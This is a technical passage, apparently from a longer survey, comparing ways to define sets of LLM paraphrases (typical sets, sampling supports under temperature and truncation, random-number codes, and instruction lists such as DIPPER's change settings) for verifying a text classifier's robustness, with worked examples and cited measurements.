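Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, use a different reference point. At each step t of an output, the model has a distribution over the next token, and that distribution has an entropy H_t. Add these up along the output to get its path entropy, H₁ + … + H_n. The pathwise typical set contains the outputs whose surprisal is close to their own path entropy:

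{y : |−log p(y|x) − (H₁ + … + H_n)| / n < ε}.

The path entropy varies between outputs, but its average over random draws is H(x). One forward pass over a token sequence gives every H_t, so checking whether the sequence belongs to the set doesn't require estimating H(x).

The table applies both definitions to the example, with all values in nats for the whole output.

| Output | Surprisal | Distance from H(x) | Path entropy | Distance from path entropy |
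|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was decent | 0.97 | −0.93 | 1.88 | −0.90 |
| The film was fairly good | 1.51 | −0.39 | 1.88 | −0.37 |
| The film was not half bad | 3.46 | +1.56 | 1.88 | +1.58 |
| The film proved decent / fairly good (each) | 3.35 | +1.45 | 1.75 | +1.61 |
| The movie was decent | 2.37 | +0.47 | 2.23 | +0.14 |
| The movie was fairly good | 2.91 | +1.01 | 2.23 | +0.68 |
| The movie was not half bad | 4.85 | +2.95 | 2.23 | +2.63 |
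| The movie proved decent / fairly good (each) | 2.96 | +1.06 | 2.09 | +0.86 |
| This picture was decent | 3.22 | +1.32 | 0.73 | +2.49 |

Bands of 0.5 and 1.1 nats select the same outputs under both definitions. At 1.5 nats, the classical set has nine members, while the pathwise set still has six. The output "This picture was decent" shows why the sets differ. Its first phrase is improbable and the rest is certain, so its path entropy is low, and its surprisal is further from that path entropy than from H(x).

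The definitions can differ much more on greedy outputs, which take the most probable token at every step. If a step offers two tokens with probabilities q and 1 − q, the likelier token's surprisal falls short of the step's entropy by (1 − q) log(q/(1 − q)). This shortfall is 0.22 nats at q = 0.9 and only 0.046 at q = 0.99. Mudireddy and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9. Its most probable string, one token repeated throughout, is atypical for any ε below 0.22. When every token on the greedy path is nearly certain, the shortfall almost disappears and the pathwise set includes the greedy output again.

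Suppose that a 25-token output begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, each step has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. After B, each step has two equally likely tokens. The entropy of the whole distribution is 8.13 nats, but the greedy output has a surprisal of 0.75 nats and every output that begins with B has a surprisal of 17.55. With a band of 0.1 nats per token, the classical set excludes all of these outputs and holds 1.3% of the probability. The pathwise set contains the greedy output and all 2²⁴ outputs that begin with B, which together have 87% of the probability.

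A paraphraser's near-certain path could well be a copy of the source. Once an output has repeated the first half of a sentence word for word, the model may assign the second half a probability close to one. The pathwise set would then include the copy, which the classical set excludes.

### The convergence result

Mudireddy and colleagues prove that, for every ε > 0, the probability that surprisal per token and average path entropy differ by more than ε tends to zero as the number of tokens n grows. The tokens may depend on one another in any way, and the process need not be stationary.

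The proof assumes that token surprisal is at most some constant L, or equivalently that every token the model can produce has at least some minimum probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰. Mudireddy and colleagues say that any practical LLM easily satisfies this. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) gives a shorter proof and justifies the bound by the limited numerical precision of transformers.

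Let Z_t be the surprisal of token t minus H_t. Given the prefix, the expected value of Z_t is zero, because H_t is the expected surprisal at that step. Earlier deviations therefore give no hint of the next one's sign, and the deviations are uncorrelated. Their variances simply add up, to at most nL², so the average deviation has a variance of at most L²/n. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, then gives

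P(|average of Z_t| > ε) ≤ L²/(nε²).

This bound is useless for a single sentence. With a minimum token probability of 10⁻¹⁰, L is 23 nats, and for 25 tokens and ε = 0.5 the right-hand side is 85, although a probability can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 42,000 tokens.

Mudireddy and colleagues also offer a sharper version that uses the spread of token surprisal. If λ_t is the standard deviation of surprisal at step t and λ = (1/n)√(Σλ_t²), they claim that the average deviation exceeds αλ with probability at most 1/α². They argue for this informally by replacing the model with one that draws each token independently from the distributions along a fixed string. Because λ varies between outputs, the bound is most reliable when the steps are independent.

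If an output consists of 25 independent choices, each with the probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 that follow "The film was" in the example, then each λ_t is 0.56 nats, so λ is 0.11. A 95% guarantee needs a band that extends 0.5 nats per token on either side of the entropy. For the whole output, that is 12.5 nats on either side of 20.6. The most probable output has a surprisal of 12.8 nats, which is above the band's lower edge of 8.1 nats, so the band excludes no output for being too probable and the set is a threshold set. A normal approximation would more than halve the width, but it carries no guarantee.

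Mudireddy and colleagues generated texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, some of them 10,240 tokens long, choosing each token from the 100 most probable. In every run they plot, surprisal per token stayed within 2λ of the average path entropy. Under Llama, texts from other sources fell outside this range. Surprisal was several λ too high for an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro. It was several λ too low for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, and Mudireddy and colleagues attribute this to memorisation.

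If the same holds for rewordings, a perturbation set defined as one paraphraser's typical set may omit good rewordings by people or other LLMs. The effect should be weaker for a single sentence, because λ is larger at 25 tokens than at a thousand, so the same offset per token matters less.

The paper also claims that the typical set is an exponentially vanishing share of all grammatical strings. It takes the number of grammatical strings of length n to be 2^(n·h_max) and assumes that the model's average entropy, in bits, stays below h_max by a fixed gap Δh on every long string. Typical strings then have probabilities above roughly 2^(−n(h_max − Δh)), which limits their number and makes their share about 2^(−nΔh). With a gap of half a bit and 25 tokens, that is one string in 5,800. This result depends mostly on the assumed gap, and almost all grammatical strings are unrelated to x anyway.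 Whether every member can be checked depends on the absolute size of the set.

### How many typical outputs there are

The branching factor gives a rough idea of that size. A tree with N steps and B branches at each step has B^N complete paths. Setting B^N equal to the effective number of outputs, e^H, gives B = e^(H/N), the exponential of the average entropy per token.

Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they compute the entropy of each next-token distribution exactly and average along the output. For long ones, they use surprisal per token, which the convergence result justifies. They recommend switching somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens, so the exact calculation is probably still the one they would advise for a one-sentence paraphrase. They sampled at temperature 1 with top-p truncation (p = 0.9), so their branching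 factors leave out the least likely tokens at each step.

The main experiments compared base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with aligned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions and human preferences. The tasks were answering exam questions, writing on a topic while avoiding banned words, writing news articles and stories, and continuing random strings. Further tests covered summarization, multilingual prompts and models from the OLMo-2 and Qwen3 families. Alignment typically divided the branching factor by two to five, and in some cases the branching factor at the first positions of the output fell from about 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to decline as the output grew longer, even for random strings.

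Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) report more recent measurements in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, based on 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. The table shows the effective number of 25-token outputs, assuming a constant branching factor.

| Branching factor | Where it comes from | Outputs of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Aligned models, first positions (Yang and colleagues) | 95 |
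| 1.55 | Qwen3-8B Instruct, sentence completion (Cheng and colleagues) | 57,000 |
| 2 | Illustration | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| 2.53 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sentence completion (Cheng and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12 | Base models, first positions (Yang and colleagues) | 9.5 × 10²⁶ |

Small errors in the branching factor matter because raising it by 10% multiplies the number of 25-token outputs by about eleven. Yang and colleagues advise reading their values as lower bounds, because their entropy estimates for Llama 3 rose steadily as they increased the samples from 4 to 64. They also note that the average over samples is unbiased, so the estimates probably rose because most small samples miss the rare, surprising outputs, while a few overestimate the entropy. The branching factor also doesn't reflect output length. In Cheng and colleagues' story task, fine-tuning cut Gemma 3's branching factor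 from 8.68 to 2.16 but raised the entropy of the whole output from 692 to 892 nats.

None of these factors come from paraphrasing. Rewording leaves less freedom than writing a story, so the lower rows of the table may be too pessimistic, but that is a guess.

*Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) lists the probable outputs for a single request for a creative paraphrase, at a high temperature. The top output had a probability of 73%, and the next was 41 times less likely. About 23% of the probability lay in outputs that each had less than 0.1%. If the outputs in this tail have an average surprisal of 10 nats, the entropy is about 2.7 nats. The top output's surprisal is then 2.4 nats below the entropy, and the surprisal of every output in the tail is at least 4.2 nats above it. A classical band of 2 nats around the entropy would therefore hold at most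 4% of the probability.

### Typicality as a robustness requirement

In the example, a classifier that mislabels "The film was decent" still passes on the typical set with a band of 0.5 nats. Users would meet that failure more often than any other, so a robustness claim that ignores it is hard to defend. The obvious remedy is to drop the lower limit on surprisal and require only that it be at most H(x) + b. This again gives a threshold set, but the threshold, e^(−(H(x)+b)), now depends on the source and is lower when the source allows more freedom in paraphrasing. The set would also include the copy of the source again, which is harmless, and any very probable empty output, which could count as a failure.

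The entropy H(x) must usually be estimated, so it is uncertain whether outputs near the edges of the classical set belong to it. In the example, the surprisal of a random output has a standard deviation of 0.95 nats, so an estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.1 nats. "The movie was decent" lies only 0.03 nats inside the 0.5-nat band, and an estimate from another 100 draws could easily put it outside. Fixing the estimate in advance makes the set exact. A proof about its members then has no statistical error, though the band may be centred slightly away from the true entropy.

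Searching a typical set is no easier than searching a threshold set. A search can permanently discard a prefix that passes the upper edge of the classical band, just as it can with a threshold, but it can't discard one for falling short of the lower edge, because a prefix that is still too predictable can become typical later. The search therefore explores the same tree as for the enclosing threshold set and then discards some of the outputs it finds.

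Pathwise sets are even harder to search. The prefix "The movie" has a surprisal 0.62 nats above its path entropy, which puts it outside a band of 0.5. After two more likely tokens, "The movie was decent" is only 0.14 nats above and belongs to the set. A prefix above the band can re-enter it when a probable token follows at a high-entropy step, so a search can safely discard the prefix only if it has a bound on how much the remaining steps could reduce the gap.

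### Typicality at every token

Meister and colleagues remove this difficulty with a stricter condition. Their locally typical set requires every token to have a surprisal within ε of the entropy of the next-token distribution at its position. One token outside this range disqualifies an output whatever follows, so a search can discard the prefix immediately. Every locally typical output also belongs to the pathwise set for the same ε, because if every deviation is below ε, so is their average. Meister and colleagues prove that locally typical outputs also belong to the classical set when tokens are independent and identically distributed, but they note that no strong relation holds in general.

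With ε = 0.7, the locally typical set in the example consists of the same six outputs as the set for τ = 0.05. It excludes both failures because "not half bad" is 2.17 nats more surprising than the average choice at that point. The drawback of this stricter rule is that a single unexpected idiom excludes an otherwise ordinary sentence, and here that idiom is the only phrase on which the classifier fails.

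The sampling method that Meister and colleagues derive from this idea fixes a share of probability instead of ε. At each step it ranks the tokens by the distance between their surprisal and the entropy, and keeps the closest until their total probability reaches that share. After "The film was", the entropy is 0.82 nats, so "fairly good" (surprisal 1.05) is closer to it than "decent" (0.51). With a share of 0.9, the method keeps both and drops "not half bad". With a share of 0.2, it keeps only "fairly good" and excludes "decent", even though "decent" is the most probable phrase.

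Meister and colleagues tested shares of 0.2 and 0.95 on story writing with GPT-2. Human raters gave the stories average scores of 4.15 and 4.13, compared with 4.13 for top-p sampling at 0.95. These differences are no larger than the standard error of 0.02. They add that the method keeps the same tokens as top-p when only a few next tokens are plausible. If an aligned paraphraser has a branching factor near 1.2, the two methods should therefore allow nearly the same rewordings.

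## Sets defined by temperature, truncation and random numbers

Running a paraphraser requires a sampling rule, and that rule already defines a perturbation set. This set, called the sampling support, contains every output with probability above zero under the rule. If the classifier gives every output in this set the same label as the original text, no paraphrase produced under these settings can change the label. The settings that matter most are the temperature, which reweights the tokens, and the truncation rule, which forbids some of them.

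### Temperature

At each step the model gives every token v a score z_v, called its logit. Softmax with temperature T turns the logits into probabilities:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v/T) / Σ exp(z_u/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. A low temperature favours the leading token, and a high one flattens the distribution.

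Every token stays possible at any T above zero because softmax never returns exactly 0. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so samplers use greedy decoding, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes, and only one output is possible. The table shows the effect in the example with eleven outputs.

| T | Outputs in the support | Probability of "This picture was decent" | Failure mass |
|---|---|---|---|
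| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.129 | 0.083 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the failure mass to an eighth, which matters a great deal for estimating it. It does not help verification, because "The film was not half bad" is in the support at every temperature above zero. At T = 0, verification takes one run of the classifier but covers only one text.

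Computers round very small numbers to zero, below about 10⁻⁴⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic, so the support of a real sampler can shrink at extreme settings. At T = 0.05, a token that was about 180 times less likely than the top token before temperature scaling falls below that limit. The set then depends on the number format as well as the model.

Samplers apply the temperature separately at each step. Raising the probability of each whole output to the power 1/T and rescaling gives a different distribution. At T = 0.5, "This picture was decent" would then have a probability of 0.0075 instead of 0.0029. Tempering whole outputs preserves their order, so it yields the same threshold sets with different values of τ. Tempering each step can change the order. "The film proved decent" is less probable than "This picture was decent" before tempering (0.035 against 0.04) but more probable after it (0.0053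 against 0.0029), because tempering each step sharply lowers the probability of the unusual opening "This picture", even though the rest of that sentence is certain. A threshold set is therefore well defined only if one states the temperature used to compute the probabilities.

The two methods also differ as T approaches zero. Tempering whole outputs puts all the probability on the most probable output, which was often the empty text in the translation experiments, while tempering each step leads to the greedy output. Ordinary samplers can't temper whole outputs, because choosing even the first token would require summing over every output that begins with each candidate token.

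### Top-k, top-p and min-p

A truncation rule removes unlikely tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes two common rules. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order from the most probable until their total probability reaches p. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) explains a newer rule, min-p, which sets the cutoff as a fraction of the most probable token's probability. With a setting of 0.1, it keeps tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one.

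With top-p at 0.93, the first step of the example keeps "The film" and "The movie", which have a combined probability of 0.96, and drops "This picture". After "The film", "was" has a probability of only 0.90, so the rule also keeps "proved". After "The film was" or "The movie was", the rule keeps "decent" and "fairly good", which together have 0.95, and drops "not half bad". This leaves eight outputs, none of which is a failure.

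| Rule | Setting | Outputs permitted | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-k | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Top-k | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Top-p | 0.85 | 6 | 0 |
| Top-p | 0.93 | 8 | 0 |
| Top-p | 0.98 | 11 | 2 |
| Min-p | 0.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Min-p | 0.1 | 8 | 0 |
| Min-p | 0.05 | 11 | 2 |

Checking the eight outputs proves that the truncated paraphraser's failure mass is exactly zero. Checking a threshold set cannot prove this, because the paraphraser can still produce outputs below the threshold. The proof also doesn't cover the paraphraser without truncation, which produces outputs outside the set of eight in about 8% of draws. That share can be far higher for longer outputs. Top-p at 0.93 guarantees only that each step keeps 93% of the probability, so over 25 steps the truncated set is guaranteed to keep only 0.93²⁵, or about 16%.

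If the rule permits m_t tokens at step t regardless of the prefix, the number of outputs is the product m₁ × m₂ × … × m_N. If the number of permitted tokens depends on the prefix, the number of outputs is the number of complete paths in the tree of permitted tokens. Top-k makes the product extremely large. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, note that the developers of the Qwen models, which have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, recommend k = 20. That permits 20²⁵, or about 3 × 10³², outputs of 25 tokens, including many that contain a nearly impossible token at a step where the model gave another token almost all the probability.

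Top-p and min-p adapt the number of permitted tokens to the model's confidence. If one token has a probability of 0.95, top-p at 0.93 permits only that token. If twenty steps of a 25-token output permit one token each and the other five permit three each, there are only 3⁵ = 243 possible outputs. But when the probability is spread over many tokens, top-p may keep hundreds of them. The branching factor can understate the number of permitted tokens because it weights them by probability. A step with one token at 0.9 and nine sharing the remaining 0.1 has a branching factor of 1.7, but a proof has to cover all ten branches.

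Temperature affects the set if the sampler applies it before truncation. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* points out that a nucleus selected before temperature scaling doesn't depend on the temperature. In the example, suppose T is 0.5 and top-p is 0.98. If truncation comes first, all eleven outputs remain, including both failures. If temperature comes first, the sharper distribution reaches 0.98 sooner, and only six outputs remain, none of them failures. Two programs with the same settings can thus give opposite results on whether the classifier is robust. Top-k avoids this problem because temperature never changes the order of the tokens.

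### Why support and likelihood disagree

A truncation rule compares each token with the alternatives at its own step, while a likelihood threshold applies only to the product of the token probabilities. At top-p 0.93, the set contains "The film proved decent", with an original probability of 0.035, but excludes "This picture was decent", with 0.04, so no value of τ produces this set.

The disagreement becomes very large over longer outputs. Suppose an output consists of twenty permitted tokens, each with probability 0.3. Its probability is 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Another output begins with a forbidden token of probability 0.04 and continues with nineteen tokens of probability 0.95 each. Its probability is about 0.015, more than 400 million times that of the permitted output.

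Which set is preferable depends on the claim. If the paraphraser will run with truncation, the support contains exactly the outputs users can receive, and the outputs it excludes are irrelevant, however probable they are. If the paraphraser only stands in for human writers, the case for the support is much weaker, because a writer may well choose an unusual opening and continue conventionally, and truncation applied at each step excludes every such sentence.

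### Testing membership

A token sequence belongs to the support if the truncation rule permits every token in it, including the end marker, so one forward pass is enough to test membership. As with a locally typical set, a search can discard a prefix as soon as it contains a forbidden token.

The test assumes that the model returns the same probabilities every time, but real systems often don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its value. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in LLMs. The result is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added together first, but 1 if they are added to 1 one at a time, because each is then lost in rounding.

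Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab concludes that identical requests get different answers mainly because the batch size varies with the load on the server.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching. They ran a small Qwen model over the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and counted how often the most probable token changed. In float16, a 16-bit format more precise than bfloat16, it changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were near-ties, with the top two logits less than 0.05 apart. In a comparison of formats on one GPU, the count was 320 in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so the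 differences came from batching, not chance.

A small numerical difference at one decoding step can change every later token. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answering mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. These answers could run to thousands of tokens, so a one-sentence paraphrase is much less likely to diverge, but decoding at T = 0 still does not always produce the same output.

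### Tokens near the cutoff

With truncation, small numerical differences matter most at the cutoff rather than at the top of the list. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) recorded token probabilities over 50 runs for several models and four kinds of processor. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied very little. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax compressed the differences at the extremes. Rare tokens can therefore still overtake one another, and a swap across the cutoff changes the membership of a top-k set.

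Price and colleagues sent the same prefix to a model up to 64 times and collected every token that appeared in the top 20. On average, the collection exceeded 20 tokens by 3–5% for four ordinary models and by about 10% for a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its parts. The largest collection had 35 tokens. An excess of 5% at every step would multiply the number of possible 25-token outputs by 3.4.

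Top-p is sensitive to rounding and implementation details when the running total is close to p. In the example, the probabilities of "decent" and "fairly good" add up to exactly 0.95. At p = 0.95, if rounding lowers that total by a billionth, the rule also permits "not half bad", and the set grows from eight outputs with no failures to ten with two failures. A program that requires the total to exceed p, not just reach it, permits the phrase even without rounding.

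Such changes barely affect an estimate of the failure mass. Price and colleagues compare two servers by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the servers give to any event. Failure is one such event, so the failure masses on the two servers differ by at most that distance. Tokens that cross a cutoff usually have little probability, so they add little to the distance. Such changes can still invalidate a verified claim, because one new member of the set can refute it, however improbable that member is.

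One remedy is to verify a slightly larger set than the sampler uses. Min-p keeps or drops a token based on the gap between its logit and the highest logit. If rounding can change this gap by at most g, a proof for the setting m·e⁻ᵍ covers every run with the setting m. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 99.9% of changes to the gap between the two leading tokens were at most 0.047 in float16 and 0.375 in bfloat16. For a min-p of 0.1, these margins lower the setting to 0.095 and 0.069. "Not half bad" is a twelfth (0.083) as probable as "decent", so the float16 set excludes it and the proof still succeeds, but the bfloat16 set includes it and the proof fails. Both margins were measured on leading tokens and are not proved limits, so a result that relies on them is weaker than verification.

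Another remedy is to remove the variation by fixing the batch shape, hardware and software. This gave identical results in the control runs and makes the support well defined, but the deployed paraphraser must then run under the same conditions. Computing in 32-bit arithmetic helps across machines, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time. As a compromise, they store the weights in 16 bits and compute in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference and kept divergence below 3.4%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to eliminate the variation through training, by rewarding a small model for a wider gap between its two most likely tokens. This reduced the changes by 35% but lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

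### One number as a latent code

Image generators are convenient to verify because they have a latent code z, which paraphrasers seem to lack. But a sampler's only source of chance is its random numbers, so Mudireddy and colleagues write the output as a deterministic function of the prompt and a pseudo-random sequence. These random numbers might therefore serve as z, with a ball around them as the perturbation set.

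Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Arithmetic Sampling*, show that a single random number, called a code, is enough to sample a complete output. They put the vocabulary in a fixed order and divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a piece as long as its probability. They then divide each piece among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on. Each complete output ends up with its own interval, as long as the output's probability, so a code drawn uniformly from [0, 1] selects the output with that probability.

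| Codes | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.378 | The film was decent | positive |
| 0.378 to 0.5985 | The film was fairly good | positive |
| 0.5985 to 0.63 | The film was not half bad | negative |
| 0.63 to 0.665 | The film proved decent | positive |
| 0.665 to 0.70 | The film proved fairly good | positive |
| 0.70 to 0.7936 | The movie was decent | positive |
| 0.7936 to 0.8482 | The movie was fairly good | positive |
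| 0.8482 to 0.856 | The movie was not half bad | negative |
| 0.856 to 0.908 | The movie proved decent | positive |
| 0.908 to 0.96 | The movie proved fairly good | positive |
| 0.96 to 1 | This picture was decent | positive |

Decoding does not require a table. The code 0.6 lies in the first 0.70 of the interval, so the output begins with "The film". Dividing 0.6 by 0.70 gives 0.857, which is below 0.90, so the next word is "was". Dividing 0.857 by 0.90 gives 0.952, which is just above the 0.95 covered by "decent" and "fairly good", so the output ends in "not half bad".

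The code is continuous and bounded, like the ball of latent codes, but closeness has a different meaning here. Outputs with a common prefix occupy one unbroken stretch, so nearby codes often give texts that begin with the same words but may differ in everything else. Code 0.629 gives a failure and 0.631 gives a safe output, while the two failures, which have the same cause, are more than 0.2 apart. The outputs on either side of 0.70 differ from the first phrase on. Reordering the vocabulary would change which texts are neighbours, but each text would still have only two neighbours because the codes lie on a single line.

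Any score computed from the output is a step function of the code, as Vilnis and colleagues note. The classifier's label is constant inside an interval and can change at its edge, so attackers have no gradient to follow and verifiers have no slope to bound. To prove that every code between 0.2 and 0.5 is safe, a verifier has to find every output whose interval overlaps that range, and to cover all of [0, 1] it has to list every output. Although the code is a single number, it needs about 40 binary digits to identify an output with a probability of one in a trillion.

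The map can still be used to find every member of a threshold set. If codes are 1/N apart, every interval of length 1/N or more contains at least one of them. Decoding N evenly spaced codes therefore gives every output with a probability of at least 1/N, which is the whole threshold set for τ = 1/N. In the example, decoding the twenty codes 0, 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.95 gives all six members of the set for τ = 0.05 and three less probable outputs, including both failures. The method is exact if the arithmetic is exact, and it takes a thousand runs of the paraphraser for τ = 0.001.

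Even spacing also improves estimates. Vilnis and colleagues shift all the codes by the same random amount, which keeps the average unbiased. With this method, they more than halved the standard deviation of their translation quality estimates. In *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) found that samples drawn from evenly spaced codes were more diverse than independent ones and raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 3 to 5 percentage points when the model combined several answers.

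### Gumbel noise as a latent code

A second construction uses many random numbers instead of one. It adds independent noise U_v to each token's logit z_v and selects the token with the largest sum. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, this selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction to separate the model's computation from chance. All the randomness is in the noise, so the model's output is deterministic once the noise is fixed.

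In the example, the log probabilities of "decent", "fairly good" and "not half bad" after "The film was" are −0.51, −1.05 and −3.00, and they can serve as logits. Adding noise of 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0 gives sums of −0.31, −0.95 and 0. The largest sum belongs to "not half bad", so the output is a failure. Reducing the last noise value to 2.6 changes the output to "decent".

This code has a natural ball, in which each noise value changes by at most ε. If the winning token leads by more than 2ε at every step, every point in the ball produces the original text, so the ball contains no rewordings. Once the radius is large enough to change a token, the model computes new logits for all later steps, and the rest of the sentence may change too. An output of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 also requires 800,000 noise values, compared with 128 latent numbers for the rotated digits.

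One advantage of noise codes over ordinary sampling is that they can start from an existing text. Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that would have made the model write a given sentence. Many noise values fit the same sentence, so their algorithm draws one at random. They then run a modified model with the same noise to see how the sentence would have turned out. In tests with GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, even narrowly targeted modifications had side effects. Changes aimed at gender, for instance, also altered unrelated continuations, so reusing the noise evidently doesn't preserve the rest of the meaning.

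Rounding affects these codes as well, so a code close to an edge can produce either of two texts. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) check whether a provider ran the promised model by repeating its computation with the same random seed. The seed almost determines the output, but harmless numerical differences still make some reruns diverge, and their method has to allow for them.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) may come closest to providing a latent space for rewriting. It generates altered versions of student writing by recovering noise from a reference text and using it as an adjustable control over how closely the new text resembles the reference. The noise therefore has a practical meaning that the position of a code in [0, 1] lacks. But the generated texts only tend to resemble the reference, and no known radius in noise space guarantees that every text within it preserves the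 meaning of the source.

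## Sets defined by rewriting instructions and a meaning check

A paraphraser needs an instruction as well as a source text, and changing the instruction changes the probabilities throughout the tree. Instructions can therefore define the perturbation set as the rewordings a fixed paraphraser writes when told, for example, to "make it formal" or "reorder the clauses". This definition requires no access to token probabilities, but how much it restricts the set depends on who chooses the instructions and how the paraphraser decodes.

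### Fixed lists and free choice

Suppose the list has m instructions and the paraphraser decodes deterministically. With g(i, x) for its output under instruction i, the set is

S(x) = {g(1, x), …, g(m, x)}.

The set has at most m members, and fewer if two instructions give the same text. Running the paraphraser and the classifier m times each is enough for verification because it checks every member. Unlike in a threshold set, a forty-token paraphrase is no harder to include than a ten-token one.

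The result depends heavily on which instructions are on the list. In the film example, suppose "make it brief" gives "The film was decent" and "make it formal" gives "The film proved fairly good". The classifier passes on both. If we add "make it casual" and the paraphraser returns "The movie was not half bad", the classifier fails. Small details of an instruction's wording matter too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses a single instruction to write five paraphrases of each benchmark question and avoid negations. A paraphraser that followed it would never write "not half bad", so both failures in the example would disappear from the set.

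If the paraphraser samples its output, each instruction i has its own distribution p_i(y|x). Let w_i be the share of requests that use instruction i. The outputs then follow the mixture

p(y|x) = w₁p₁(y|x) + … + w_m p_m(y|x),

and the failure mass is the same weighted average of the failure masses under each instruction. If it is 0.04 under a neutral instruction and 0.30 under a casual one, equal weights give 0.17, but a population that uses the neutral instruction 90% of the time has a failure mass of only 0.066. An estimate from samples, with its confidence interval, therefore applies only to the stated weights.

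A likelihood threshold can apply to the mixture or to each instruction separately. Suppose an output has probability 0.06 under the casual instruction and almost none under the neutral one, so its probability in an equal mixture is about 0.03. With τ = 0.05, the output is in the casual instruction's threshold set but not in the mixture's. The union of the separate threshold sets includes it, but the maximum size rises from 1/τ to m/τ for m instructions.

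If any instruction is allowed, the set contains nearly every text that the model can copy. For example, "Reply only with: The film was terrible" makes an LLM that follows instructions write exactly that, whatever the source text. Limiting the instruction's length does not help much, since a short instruction can dictate a short text. Templates avoid this problem if their blanks have a fixed list of options. "Rewrite this in a ___ tone" with seven permitted tones amounts to seven instructions, but a template whose blank accepts any words has the same problem.

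### Dials for the amount of change

Some paraphrasers have a numerical setting for how much to change. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built the best-known, DIPPER, to test detectors of machine-written text (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*). They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. For each pair they computed a lexical code L, which measures how few words the passages share, and an order code O, which measures how differently the shared words are arranged. Both take the values 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and L = 20 means that roughly 20% of the words differ. The codes appear as text in front of the passage, so the model learns to associate each number with an amount of change. Users then set the amount of change by writing the codes they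 want in the same place.

Unlike balls of increasing radius, the sets defined by a dial like this are not nested. With deterministic decoding, each setting gives one output, and the outputs at L = 20 and L = 40 usually differ. With sampling, a model that has learned to change about 40% of the words at L = 40 gives light edits less probability than it does at L = 20, so a light edit can meet a likelihood threshold at L = 20 and miss it at L = 40. The set at a high setting is more like a ring than a ball, so a proof for L = 60 does not cover L = 20.

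Taking all the outputs for settings up to L gives nested sets. With deterministic decoding and all 36 combinations of the two codes, the largest set has at most 36 members. One can also measure the change in each finished output and keep the outputs whose change is below a limit, which works for any paraphraser.

Higher settings tend to change the text more, including its meaning. Krishna and colleagues asked three English teachers and editors to rate 20 paraphrases at each of three lexical settings. The raters judged the paraphrase nearly or approximately equivalent to the source in 95.0% of ratings at L = 20, 78.3% at 40 and 70.0% at 60. These percentages are rough, because there were few paraphrases and all three raters chose the same point on the scale for only 28.3% of them.

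DIPPER's L setting controls the distribution of edit distances but does not limit the distance for any single output. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) used DIPPER as a comparison for another rewriting method and chose L = 20 because it gave the distribution of edit distances closest to that method's. High values of L also tend to change proper nouns. *TATA* (2023) trains a model to detect whether a text supports or opposes a given target, and it kept L at 20 because replacing the target's name can change the correct answer.

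### Adding a meaning check
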